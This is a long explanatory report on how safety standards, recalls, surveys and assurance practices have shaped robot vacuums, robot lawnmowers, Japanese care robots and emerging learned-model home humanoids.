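More such projects may be under way. In Asia Times, a researcher describes a Tokyo laboratory where a humanoid robot practises lifting a mannequin out of bed. The engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. If they give up, they will have no customers to notify and no product to recall, so the public may never learn whether the robot was unsafe, too expensive or bad at lifting. Agencies that fund such research could ask each team why it stopped and publish the answers.

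## Why did robot vacuums and lawnmowers spread under safety rules?

Robot vacuums and lawnmowers do one useful job at a price many families can afford, and their safety rules are written for that job. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation, an industry body, surveys a changing sample of suppliers and strongly discourages comparing one annual report with another. For example, the growth rate implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the previous report gave 20.1 million.

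That earlier report, the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), shows how few of these machines provide care. About 97% of them, some 19.5 million, did domestic tasks. The federation registered only 536 sales of robots for care at home, or one for roughly every 36,000 domestic robots. The care figure is probably too low, since South Korean local governments alone have given out thousands of Hyodol dolls, which the federation may put in another category. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, domestic robots would outsell care robots by more than 360 to one.

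The federation notes that care robots need to be safer and more reliable because they work closely with people in less predictable surroundings. That is surely part of the explanation, but care robots also cost more and have fewer potential buyers.

### A vacuum cleaner that moves by itself

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical goods, has one general safety standard for household appliances and a supplement for each type. iRobot began selling the Roomba robot vacuum in 2002, but the supplement for vacuum cleaners didn't mention such machines until July 2006, when an amendment added "automatic battery-powered cleaners" to its scope (IEC, 2006).

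Robot vacuums required only a small change to the safety rules. Test laboratories already knew how to check ordinary vacuums for the risk of electric shock, overheating and fire, so they mainly needed a repeatable way to run a cleaner that moves on its own. Under the IEC amendment, the tester puts the robot on a standard carpet, with a clean dust bag or filter, inside a frame 1.5 metres square. The eighth edition of the supplement (IEC, 2026) still covers robot and ordinary vacuums together.

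A maker of robot vacuums or lawnmowers can work through a list of known tests, whereas a maker of care robots has to work out much of that list for itself under ISO 13482. In the European Union, the vacuum or lawnmower maker can normally declare conformity itself. In the United States, no federal agency approves a vacuum before sale, although large retailers usually want a mark from a testing laboratory.

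Large production runs also spread the cost of safety testing over more units. Safety work costing 50 million yen would add 250,000 yen to the cost of each care bed in a run of 200, but only 50 yen to each vacuum in a run of a million.

Robot vacuums typically weigh a few kilograms and have weak wheel motors, so they are inherently safe in much the same way as Wakamaru, Mitsubishi's home robot. Unlike Wakamaru, they clean floors, and they cost far less.

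### What a robot mower has to pass

Mowers are a harder test of whether safety rules hold back sales, because they have spinning blades. In April 2008 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2008) announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott robot mowers. The blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a foot could reach them through the gap at the side. One customer had suffered minor cuts. The importer offered repairs.

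The first international standard for robot mowers came out four years later, and a European version followed in 2015. It includes tests for both of the LawnBott's faults. These are some of the main rules after an amendment that Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2021), published in English:

| Danger | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Someone lifts or tilts the mower | The blades stop within 2 seconds of the sensor reacting |
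| The mower hits someone | No more than 5 joules of energy, and no more than 260 newtons of force for the first half-second or 130 newtons after that |
| The mower leaves the lawn | It crosses the boundary by no more than its own length |
| The mower loses the boundary signal | It travels no more than 1 metre, and the blades stop within 5 seconds |
| Someone needs to stop it quickly | A large raised button on top stops all moving parts and overrides every other control |

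For the foot test, the tester pushes a dummy foot under the edge of the cover, all the way around the machine, tilting the foot by up to 15°. The tester stops when the push reaches 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, or when the mower moves. The foot must not have entered the path of the blades by then, according to a catalogue summary from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical goods. The 2015 edition, BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances*, also includes a test with a dummy finger.

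The dummy feet got smaller over time. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018) added one for a standing child, and the catalogue keywords for CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020) include a test for a kneeling child's foot. Makers had time to adapt because national bodies could keep conflicting standards until January 2020, two years after the first amendment came out.

Experts still disagreed about what was safe enough. The British committee voted against the whole 2015 standard because it thought the lift sensor's 60° operating angle was too large. BSI, as a member of CENELEC, had to publish the standard anyway, but it printed the objection at the front.

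Unlike ISO 13482, the mower standard has numerical limits on force. Its committee could set them because it knew roughly which part of the body a mower would hit, whereas a care robot might press on any part. The standard refers makers to ISO/TS 15066, the specification for industrial robots that work beside people, and the mower limits match that document's figures for the lower leg.

### How the rules affect a mower's shape

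The collision rule shows how a safety requirement can limit a design. Once the mower touches something, its wheels must stop driving it forward within a time t = D/v, where D is the distance from the front edge to the nearest point the blades can reach and v is the mower's speed. This is how long the blades would take to reach the point of contact at that speed.

Suppose a mower travels at 0.5 metres per second and its blades sit 20 centimetres behind the front edge. If the front edge touches something, the mower has 0.4 seconds to stop before the blades reach it. Moving the blades to within 5 centimetres of the edge would let them cut closer to a wall but leave only 0.1 seconds. Slowing the mower to 12.5 centimetres per second would restore the 0.4 seconds, but the lawn would take four times as long to mow. This trade-off favours a small cutting disc under a much wider cover, which is why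 many robot mowers leave an uncut strip beside walls and fences.

After stopping, the mower has to drive off in another direction. If it can't get clear of the obstacle within 3 seconds of first touching it, the blades must stop too.

The 5-joule limit on kinetic energy matters less for an ordinary garden mower. A 10-kilogram machine reaches it at 1 metre per second, and a 40-kilogram mower reaches it at half that speed.

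Testers also introduce electronic faults one at a time and repeat the stopping and boundary checks. A mower with a fault may take up to twice the normal time or distance to stop. Someone must then restart the blades by hand, and the mower may allow only one restart attempt. Software that controls these functions must meet separate requirements. This is functional safety work, but the maker knows in advance which functions and faults the tester will check, whereas Panasonic's engineers had found the equivalent work on their care bed hard to interpret.

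How much the standard shaped the modern mower's design is unclear. Husqvarna, a Swedish maker, had sold robot mowers since 1995, and a company that sells bladed machines to families has its own reasons to prevent foot injuries. The LawnBott recall is clearer evidence that outside pressure changed a machine, but it came from a regulator acting on specific defects before the standard existed. The later rules did not stop the market from growing. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), a market-research summary, counts 32.72 million cleaning robots shipped in 2025, including mowers, and names mowers and window cleaners as the main sources of growth.

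### Faults that appear after the sale

A mower that passes every test when new can become dangerous with wear. *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, a recall notice from Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, covers several models whose obstacle sensor mounting could stick after repeated bumps. The mower might then fail to detect someone in its way. The regulator rated the risk as serious and found that the machine didn't meet British machinery law. A local trading standards office had reported the problem.

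Batteries are another hazard. In February 2022 Husqvarna recalled about 1,400 all-wheel-drive mowers in the United States because the battery could overheat and start a fire, according to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard (Recall Alert)* (2022).

The gap in accident investigation that Winfield and Studley describe also exists for vacuums and mowers. The recalls show that regulators can still get a known defect fixed. But there is no good public data on injuries per robot in use, so the low number of recalls is only weak evidence that these machines are safe.

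### iRobot's mower and the radio telescopes

The rule that stood in the way of iRobot's mower concerned radio equipment, not blades. Most robot mowers at the time followed a wire that the owner had to lay around the lawn. iRobot wanted to replace the wire with radio beacons on short stakes, which the mower would use to work out its position. But the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the radio spectrum, banned fixed outdoor equipment of this type in the frequencies iRobot had chosen, so the company asked for a waiver.

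The National Radio Astronomy Observatory objected to the FCC waiver iRobot sought for its robot mower. The observatory's telescopes study star formation by picking up a faint signal from methanol in space, at a frequency within the range the mower would use. The observatory wanted the mowers kept at least 55 miles from its telescopes. iRobot argued that its beacons were weak and close to the ground, where trees and hills would block much of the signal. The FCC granted the waiver in August 2015 without the exclusion zones, but limited the system to home lawns.

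iRobot couldn't legally have sold this design in the United States without the waiver, however safe the blades were. But the waiver didn't get the mower into many gardens either. iRobot announced the machine, called Terra, only in January 2019, with plans to sell it in Germany and test it in the United States. It shelved the project in 2020 as it cut costs during the pandemic. The radio rule may have cost iRobot some months, while the other three and a half years before the announcement presumably went on making the mower work and deciding whether it would pay.

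### Leaked pictures and hacked vacuums

The original appliance tests dealt with injury and fire. Then makers added cameras, microphones and internet connections, which can harm people without touching them.

In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures taken inside homes by Roomba vacuums had been posted in private social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to a contractor, Scale AI, whose workers labelled objects in them to train the robot's software, and some of those workers had shared them. iRobot replied that the pictures came from modified test robots, not from ones it sold, and that the people in those homes had agreed to the recording. Some of them later told the magazine they felt misled. Better passwords would not have prevented this leak, because the workers had been given the pictures to label.

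In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities, driving them around and shouting racist abuse through their speakers, Australia's ABC News reported that October. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other websites. Security researchers had separately shown that they could get into Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth from more than 100 metres away, and ABC journalists used the method to watch a colleague through his own vacuum's camera, with his permission. A robot that weighs a few kilograms can't do much physical damage even when hacked, but a hacked lifting robot could drop someone.

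Security rules came late. According to the IEC catalogue, the 2020 edition of the general appliance standard added an annex on unauthorised access through public networks and on failed remote connections. That edition has to be used with supplements written for it, so it didn't immediately cover every type of appliance. Since April 2024 Britain has banned makers of connected consumer products from giving every unit the same easily guessed password. Since August 2025 the European Union has required internet-connected radio equipment, including most robot vacuums, to protect networks and personal data. The European Commission adopted these requirements in 2021, so the Ecovacs attacks didn't prompt them. The EU's broader Cyber Resilience Act will apply fully from December 2027.

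### Hedgehogs and mowing at night

The European mower standard explicitly leaves out environmental hazards other than noise, so it doesn't cover harm to hedgehogs. Hedgehogs come out at night, when many owners run their mowers, and curl up instead of running away.

In 2021, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and her colleagues published tests of 18 mower models on dead hedgehogs. The mowers had to touch an animal to detect it, and none detected the smallest young. Some models left no mark, while others caused severe cuts. Good design can evidently reduce the harm, but a maker could pass the human safety tests without trying to protect hedgehogs. For instance, if a mower relies on a non-contact sensor to slow down before a collision, testers following the standard check the sensor with an upright cylinder 40 centimetres high, which is much taller than a hedgehog.

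It is unclear how many hedgehogs robot mowers injure. Over about 16 months, researchers at Germany's Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research collected 370 reports of hedgehogs with cuts, and nearly half of the animals died. Strimmers and other garden tools may have caused some of those injuries, and many injured animals are never found.

In October 2024 the city of Cologne banned the use of robot mowers from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise. The rule costs little and protects hedgehogs from old mowers as well as new ones, though neighbours would have to report anyone who ignored it. Rasmussen's team has also developed a hedgehog dummy for testing mowers, which could help make them safer for hedgehogs, as the small dummy foot did for children.

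### Why a lifting robot can't follow the same route

Robot vacuums and lawnmowers show that a product can have detailed safety rules and still sell in the millions. Their narrow function helps because a committee can list what a mower's blades might reach and build a dummy to test for it. If the committee overlooks something, such as a kneeling child, it can add another test without starting again.

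The safety rules for robot lawnmowers keep people away from the blade. A lifting robot has to take hold of someone, so its maker can't cover the powerful parts or cut the power at the first touch.

Even domestic robots can be more dangerous to frail people. The mower's force limits come from research on pain. A push of 130 newtons against the shin, about the weight of 13 kilograms, might only annoy a healthy adult but knock over someone unsteady on their feet. A quiet vacuum in a dim hallway could trip the same person. The standard vacuum test puts only the robot on a frame of carpet, so it can't measure how often people would trip.

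## Did assurance demands slow deployment or redirect it?

Demands for proof of safety may have slowed care robots, redirected makers towards other kinds of machine, or mattered little beside price and usefulness. More than one of these can be true. Certification could delay a small firm's lifting arm by two years while a companion robot from a rich company fails because nobody wants it. But the three explanations lead to different predictions:

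| Explanation | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| Slowing | Makers finish robots, then wait for tests or rules. Launches jump once a standard exists. Types whose standards come late fall behind similar types. |
| Redirection | Robots that need the most proof lose ground to robots that need little. Designs and claims change where a rule applies. |
| Little effect | Certified robots sell no better than others. Robots that nobody has to certify fail just as often. Buyers mostly care about price and usefulness. |

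Proof of safety could also have sped up sales by reassuring nervous buyers, which is what Japan's government hoped for.

### Did makers wait for a standard?

No safety standard for these machines existed before 2014, and Japan's economy ministry (METI) believed this was holding makers back. The evidence for this comes mostly from the ministry's own officials, and officials seeking a budget have a reason to report problems that funding could solve. At least two makers went ahead without a standard, with Mitsubishi selling Wakamaru in 2005 and Cyberdyne renting out HAL from 2008. Mitsubishi was a large industrial group and Cyberdyne came out of a university laboratory, so smaller firms may still have hesitated.

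If many finished robots had been waiting for the standard, the number of certificates should have jumped soon after February 2014, but there were only six by late 2015 and few afterwards. Use of the machines did grow. In autumn 2025, the health ministry (MHLW) asked care providers when they had first obtained each kind of device. Of the 776 that gave a year for lifting aids, 12% had their first one by 2015, 33% got it between 2016 and 2020, and 55% between 2021 and 2025. On its own, this growth looks as if the standard had removed a barrier to the market.

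But monitoring sensors followed almost the same path. Of 2,450 providers, 12% had their first sensor by 2015, 25% got it in the next five years and 63% after that. ISO 13482 doesn't seem to apply to a sensor sheet under a mattress, so it can't explain the growth in sensors. Something that affected both kinds of device, such as subsidies or staff shortages, better explains the growth in lifting aids too. The comparison is rough because MHLW oversampled providers that claim technology-related fees, and these may have bought their sensors recently.

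Certified robots such as Wakamaru sold poorly, while Jibo and Moxie failed although nobody required them to have an ISO 13482 certificate. This also suggests that assurance demands did not slow deployment, but the evidence is much stronger for companion robots than for machines that lift people.

### The Japanese standards that had to wait

Japan's own product standards are a clearer case of delay. The AIST team that wrote safety guidelines for inexperienced makers also drafted a national standard (JIS) for each of its three product groups. AMED's final report on the project, dated May 2025, describes what happened to those drafts.

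For outdoor walking aids, the team took the existing Japanese Industrial Standard (JIS) for wheeled walkers and added safety requirements and test methods. For lifting machines that the carer doesn't wear, it did the same with two standards for hoists. An industry association has started turning these drafts into official standards.

The draft for wearable lifting aids, suits that support a carer's back, couldn't go ahead because ISO was revising ISO 13482, which covers such suits, and Japan couldn't settle its national rules before the international ones. The team planned to submit its draft when Japan next revised its national standard to match the new ISO version. More than a year later, in June 2026, ISO still listed its revision in the approval phase.

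The ISO revision delayed a Japanese standard, but it is much less clear that it delayed any suits, because makers can sell them without a JIS and certify them under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. Suits had also failed to catch on before the wait began. Nagasaki Prefecture's *令和6年度介護テクノロジー導入実態調査結果【概要】* (2025) summarises a survey of 494 care providers, and the prefecture's full report compares the results with those from fiscal 2021. Over those three years, the share of providers with wearable lifting aids rose only from 2.1% to 2.6%, while the share with other lifting aids rose from 7.1% to 13.6%, although neither type of aid had a new standard in that time.

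The suits have practical problems that could explain this and that a new standard would not solve. NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting's *介護DXに係る研究開発を行うべき重点領域の調査* (2026), a review for AMED of 212 Japanese trials of care equipment, found that suits take time to put on and are hard to use well without practice. Homes also had to rearrange the day's work so that staff did their bending and lifting in one stretch.

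The delay may matter more to companies that haven't entered the market. AMED hopes the new standards will make it easier for newcomers to enter, and a firm planning its first suit might sensibly wait to see what the next edition of ISO 13482 requires. But nobody has published a count of firms that are waiting.

ISO is also developing a standard for safety requirements that service and industrial robots share, but it may not help makers of lifting machines much either, because its working draft excludes transporting or lifting people. These makers can at least use the hoist standards, as AIST's team did.

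### What care providers have bought

MHLW's survey ran from September to November 2025 and drew 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35%. The ministry used only the 4,502 replies from randomly selected providers to estimate how common each device was. The price and abandonment figures below come from the full set of replies.

| Device | Residential facilities | Day services | Home-visit services | Median price per device | Owners that had stopped using it |
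|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 2.5% | 3.1% | ¥150,000 | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 14.7% | 2.2% | ¥2,667,000 | 2.7% |
| Lifting aids | 15.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% | ¥474,000 | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | ¥500,000 | 11.8% |
| Communication robots | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% | ¥250,000 | 18.8% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | ¥330,000 | 12.8% |

Across all services, 28.1% of providers had monitoring sensors and 9.9% had lifting aids. Software for care records and similar work was the most common technology, at 46%.

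Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果* reports similar results from a survey in October and November 2025. Of the 1,386 providers that replied, 18.6% had care robots and another 8.9% had partly introduced them. About half of these 382 providers had fully introduced monitoring or communication devices, more than had fully introduced any other type. Only 17% of the providers surveyed replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to do so, so the true share with robots could be lower.

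In Fukuoka, only 6% of providers with ten or fewer staff had any robots, compared with 72% of those with 51 to 100. Many small providers probably run home visits or day centres, so the difference may come from the type of service rather than size. Certification can't easily explain a gap this wide, because a safety certificate covers the same machine whoever buys it.

### Why others haven't bought anything

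MHLW's summary of the survey includes the reasons given by 1,292 providers with no care technology at all. They could choose several:

- Purchase cost: 67.9%
- Running cost: 48.8%
- The need for training and new ways of working: 36.1%
- No need for the technology: 29.3%
- No technology suited to how they actually work: 27.9%
- Worries about the safety of users or staff: 15.6%

Cost was also the main obstacle in Nagasaki for providers that didn't plan to adopt any technology. Only 42 providers were in this group, of which 27 (64.3%) cited cost and 17 (40.5%) doubted that the technology would work well enough.

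Subsidies don't remove all of this reluctance. In the national survey, 870 providers had no technology and had never applied for a subsidy, and about half of them said there was nothing they wanted to buy. An earlier survey of Tokyo nursing homes, *介護老人福祉施設における介護ロボットの導入に関する調査研究* by 壬生, 森 and colleagues, found that cost was an obstacle, but so were staff resistance and the work of preparing the building.

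Research on robots for people with dementia gives similar reasons. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from nine countries and grouped the barriers into ethical concerns such as privacy, technical limits, poor design, a lack of emotional connection, and cost. Most of the studies were about social robots, which don't lift people.

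These surveys of care homes fit the "little effect" explanation well. They can show that few buyers worry about safety, but not that safety work had little effect on what makers offered them. Buyers see a robot's price but not the reasons for it. If safety work adds ¥250,000 to the price of a care bed, the care home will report a problem with cost. Buyers also can't report on robots that makers abandoned before launch.

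The 15.6% who worried about safety also aren't clear evidence that assurance demands slowed deployment, because more proof of safety might have persuaded some of them to buy.

### From lifting to sensing

Sensors are three times as common as lifting aids in residential facilities, but that doesn't prove that safety demands drove makers or buyers from lifting aids to sensors. Sensors may have been more popular from the start. Ministries made both types priorities in 2013 (Nguyen and Saito, 2025, *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*), so sensors didn't have earlier government support.

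In Nagasaki, the share of providers with non-wearable lifting aids grew 1.9-fold between fiscal 2021 and 2024, as did the share with sensors. The share with mobility aids, which also carry a risk of falls, grew even faster, from 2.1% to 11.9%. The 11.9% figure is four times the national rate, so some providers may have counted ordinary walkers, and different providers responded in the two years. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a shift away from machines that touch people.

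The gap between sensors and lifting aids also nearly disappears outside residential facilities. In day services, 2.5% of providers had sensors and 1.8% had lifting aids. If people avoided lifting aids because they were dangerous or hard to certify, sensors should have been well ahead in day services too. Sensors are probably more common in residential facilities because they are most useful at night, when a few carers look after many sleeping people. Of the homes with sensors, 40% had replaced routine night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition and 36% had made rounds less frequent, but only 3% had cut night staff.

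Bathing aids are another problem for the safety explanation. They are more common than lifting aids, even though they cost far more and helping a frail person in and out of hot water is risky. But they are also an older kind of product, so makers and homes have had much longer to learn how to use them safely. Among owners that gave a date, about 12% had their first bathing aid by 2005, compared with 1% for lifting aids.

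Cost explains part of the gap. One sensor is much cheaper than one lifting aid, so a home can try a few and add more later. But homes that bought sensors had spent more in total, about ¥6.9 million for an average of 30 sensors, compared with about ¥1.7 million for three or four lifting aids in homes that had those, so homes evidently find large sums for equipment they think is worth it.

Nearly one in five owners of lifting aids had stopped using them, most often because the benefits they expected hadn't appeared. Communication robots had almost exactly the same abandonment rate, for the same main reason. These robots mostly just talk, so physical danger can't be the shared cause.

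A lifting robot also has to compete with much simpler equipment. Nguyen and Saito cite a survey of 311 care facilities in which 52.1% used sliding boards, which let a carer slide someone between a bed and a wheelchair. Only 2.7% used wearable lifting suits. A board has no motor, battery or software, and easier certification probably wouldn't make a suit as convenient.

Purchase subsidies don't explain the gap well either. For fiscal 2020, Fukuoka Prefecture raised its maximum subsidy to ¥1 million only for lifting and bathing aids, but it also began to pay for the communication networks that sensors need. In MHLW's survey, 44% of owners of lifting or mobility aids named a subsidy as one trigger for buying, compared with 40% of sensor owners. Only 126 providers answered that question for lifting and mobility aids, so the difference means little.

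The monthly fees that care insurance has paid since 2024 are a more plausible cause, because they reward the use of sensors, headsets and record software but not lifting aids. Sensors had already reached 30% of residential facilities in fiscal 2022, so the fees can't explain their early lead, but they may well have helped raise the figure to 47%. In that case, a care payer would have redirected deployment, but mainly to save labour.

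### From software safeguards to mechanical limits

The evidence for this shift is better, because engineers have explained their reasons. Panasonic's engineers built a prototype software-free safety circuit for their robotic bed because proving software safe takes so many hours. Without the demand for that proof, they would have had much less reason to avoid software.

Cost is part of the assurance explanation, because software can be cheaper than extra hardware to put in a machine but more expensive to prove safe. Technical difficulty is a stronger rival explanation. A soft cover or a weak motor protects a hand even when a blanket hides it from the sensors, so a careful engineer might choose mechanical protection without outside pressure. Mitsubishi relied on weak motors in Wakamaru nine years before ISO 13482. It did so for a certifier, but it also had its own strong reasons to avoid injuring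 a child.

Japan's new draft standards might encourage this shift. The drafts for lifting machines and walking aids build on existing standards for hoists and walkers, so a maker whose robot resembles one of these will have more ready-made tests to follow. This could favour a powered hoist over a robot with two arms. The drafts could also just reflect what sells, since AIST's team chose product groups already on the market.

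Subsidies probably had little influence here. Fukuoka Prefecture's conditions for fiscal 2024 required a robot to reduce carers' work, use suitable technology and be on general sale at a published price. A robot could meet the technology condition by using robotics to do something older equipment couldn't, which if anything favoured advanced machines over simple ones.

The demand for proof very probably changed at least one safety circuit. We don't know whether it changed many robots, because nobody has compared a large set of designs from before and after the standard. Moving protection from software into hardware needn't make a robot less useful, so even if many designs changed this way, sales might have changed little.

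### From homes to institutions

Care robots are used mostly in institutions, and most of the research on them is done there too. Of the 212 trials that NTT Data reviewed, 202 took place at least partly in residential facilities and nine involved home-visit services. Of the 35 trials of lifting aids, 34 involved residential facilities and two involved home-visit services.

This doesn't look like a retreat from homes, because few care robots were ever common there. It also has good explanations other than safety demands. NTT Data points out that a visiting carer usually works alone, has to bring any equipment along, and finds a different layout in each house. Trials of bathing equipment ran into problems with weight, power supply and setup time. A care home can store a heavy machine nearby and use it for many residents.

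Price matters more in private homes too. In a care home with ten residents who each need eight lifts a day, a ¥980,000 lifting robot would make 80 lifts a day. In a private home it would make eight, so each lift would cost ten times as much if the machine lasted equally long. Programmes that subsidise purchases by care businesses widen this gap, because families can't apply.

Only 3.1% of home-visit services had sensors, hardly more than the 2.4% with lifting aids. Sensors don't lift people, so they should be common in home care if the danger of lifting people at home were the main obstacle. The survey misses some equipment in private homes, because MHLW left out rental companies and families may rent or buy devices themselves.

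Insurance coverage doesn't consistently favour sensing either. Nguyen and Saito list Hug, the lifting robot that staff rejected in Wright's care home, as available for rental under care insurance, while a monitoring mat on the same list was not covered.

The Japanese expert panel's request for better evidence from private homes clearly worked against home use, because it delayed insurance coverage of a urination sensor. That delay was an effect of assurance, but the request concerned whether a device helps a family at home, not just whether it is safe. ISO 13482 applies in both homes and institutions, so it gives makers no direct reason to prefer institutions.

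### From medical to wellness claims

Medical-device regulation in the United States gives makers of companion robots an incentive to avoid medical claims in their marketing, because a robot sold without such claims can escape review.

Showing that makers have switched from medical to wellness claims is much harder, because it would require examples of companies that planned a medical robot, looked at the cost of approval and sold it as a wellness product instead. Cyberdyne moved in the opposite direction, winning medical approval for a version of HAL years after it began renting out the welfare version. PARO's developers have made different claims in different countries for much the same robotic seal.

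Payment rules can encourage or discourage medical claims. In Japan, a maker that wants rental income from care insurance has to avoid medical claims, while one that wants health insurance money has to prove them, as Cyberdyne did. A maker may also choose a wellness claim simply because far more people want companionship than have a particular illness.

The difficulty of proving a medical benefit also matters, since it is much easier to show that people enjoy a robot than that it improves their dementia. If a robot doesn't work as a treatment, the demand for proof has stopped a false claim rather than a useful product. Makers have a strong incentive to avoid medical claims, but there is no good evidence on how many have acted on it.

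### How far does this support causation?

The evidence is strong enough to reject the simplest account of how assurance demands slowed deployment, that many finished, useful robots were held up for lack of a safety standard. The AIST guideline project and the stalled draft for suits make a smaller delay for newcomers quite likely, but neither shows how long it lasted or how many products were lost.

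Safety demands probably changed the design of some machines, as with Panasonic's safety circuit. But sensors' usefulness at night and disappointment with lifting aids explain the survey results on sensing and lifting devices better than safety demands do. The move towards institutions has even stronger practical explanations. Price clearly affects whether a home buys anything, but it can't explain the ranking of devices by itself, since expensive bathing machines are more common than cheap communication robots.

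This favours the "little effect" explanation for robots that reached the market. Accounting for robots that never did could change that conclusion, especially robots with arms, for which there are no sales figures.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Japan's draft standards for lifting machines and outdoor walking aids are moving ahead while its draft standard for suits waits. This unintentionally creates a partial test of whether assurance demands slow deployment or redirect it. For each type, researchers could record how many new products go on sale each year, how long makers take to get from a working prototype to a first sale, and how much they spend on testing.

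Suppose that after the new standard takes effect, launches of new lifting machines rise from four to eight a year, while launches of suits rise from four to five. The estimated effect of the standard would be (8 − 4) − (5 − 4), or three extra products a year. Subtracting the change for suits removes anything that affects both types equally, such as a general increase in subsidies.

But the two types were already following different trends in Nagasaki, so some of those three products might have appeared anyway. There were also too few launches each year for a precise estimate.

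A lottery would show much more clearly whether assurance demands slow deployment or redirect it. AMED or METI could invite makers to apply for help with certification, including fees and engineers' time, and choose winners at random from those with a working prototype. Before the draw, each maker would file its planned design, price, intended users and claims. Researchers would then follow every project for five years, including any that stopped.

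If safety demands slow deployment, the winners should launch sooner and more often than the losers. If they redirect deployment, the losers should be more likely to remove an arm, weaken a motor, move from homes to institutions or drop a medical claim. If the demands matter little, the winners will get their certificates but launch and sell about as many robots as the losers.

A second lottery could test the effect of price by giving some care homes a large discount on any robot in the study. If the discount raised sales a lot and help with certification hardly did, price would be the bigger obstacle. If neither raised sales much, the robots probably weren't useful enough.

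The main difficulty is finding enough makers. The certification lottery would need about 40 makers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of projects that reach the market. Japan may not have 80 companies with a working prototype of a robot that touches people, so it might have to run the lottery over several years or together with South Korea or the European Union.

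## How are home robots that run on learned models being assured?

Makers of humanoid home robots mostly vouch for the safety of their machines themselves. They make the robots light and soft, test them in private, and keep staff ready to take control remotely. Nobody has finished a safety standard for two-legged robots in private homes, and certifiers are still working out how to assess a machine that learned its behaviour from data.

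### What changes when a robot learns its behaviour

Panasonic's engineers specified every movement the Resyone bed could make, so an assessor could check each one. Many newer robots use a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into motor commands. Engineers don't write a rule for each movement, and they can't read the model to find out how the robot will handle an unfamiliar glass.

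The intended use of a general-purpose home robot is very hard to define, because its owner might ask it to fetch a cup, a carving knife or a pan of hot oil. The maker can declare it as "household chores", but an assessor can learn little from that about which hazards to look for.

Testing a home robot on every combination of object, action, place and human situation is impractical. Suppose a robot can handle 50 kinds of object, do 20 things with each, work in 10 places, and meet people in 5 situations, such as asleep or walking past. That makes 50,000 combinations. At five minutes each, one test rig working 40 hours a week would need two years to try each combination once, and a real home contains far more than 50 objects.

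In Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies AI training data, says homes are difficult for robots because children, pets and clutter move around, the light changes, and objects are half hidden. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting data on failures and learning from them. iMerit benefits if robot makers believe this, but the comparison is reasonable, since car companies have spent years and billions on that work.

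Software updates can also make a robot's safety certificate out of date. Resyone needed a second certificate after a fairly modest redesign. According to The Robot Report, 1X promises that its humanoid robot, NEO, will gain abilities with every software update. An update that teaches a robot to load the dishwasher might also change how it carries knives. Requiring a full assessment of every update would force the maker to delay improvements, including safety fixes, but requiring none would mean the certificate soon no longer matched the robot.

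Some evidence suggests that the models themselves are weak on physical safety. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, discuss a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether AI models respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. Every leading model tested broke the limits at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and images. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Other parts of a robot can also block a bad command, so a benchmark violation would not necessarily lead to an injury. But a 30% failure rate is far too high for the model to be the only protection.

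### Why a legged robot can't just cut the power

Cutting power to the motors usually makes a wheeled robot safe, but a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

A falling humanoid can release far more energy than the limits set for other domestic robots. If a 30-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases 30 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 206 joules. That is roughly 40 times the 5 joules that the European standard allows when a robot mower hits someone. Only part of the energy would go into a person underneath, but that part could easily be enough to knock over someone frail.

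The robot therefore needs a controlled stop. It has to stay balanced while it moves away from the person and sits or kneels, and only then switch off. Its sensors, balance software, motors and battery must keep working during those few seconds, so they become part of the safety system. If the balance software is also a learned model, engineers have to prove that it is reliable in an emergency.

No software can prevent a fall if the battery fails or a knee motor seizes, so safety also depends on the robot's body. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes NEO as light and soft to the touch, with no gaps that could pinch a finger. This approach, called inherently safe design, helps whatever the cause of the fault. Mitsubishi used it for Wakamaru in 2005. But NEO also has to be strong enough to do housework. LG's home robot CLOiD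 has two arms but moves on wheels, which avoids much of the balance problem.

### Which humanoids are in private homes?

Orders for home robots are much easier to count than the robots in homes. 1X launched NEO on 28 October 2025 and took 10,000 orders in five days, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026). Oitzman reported for a robotics trade site that robots from 1X's Californian factory went first to research and to the company's own home-testing programme. The target for delivery to the first private customers is the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

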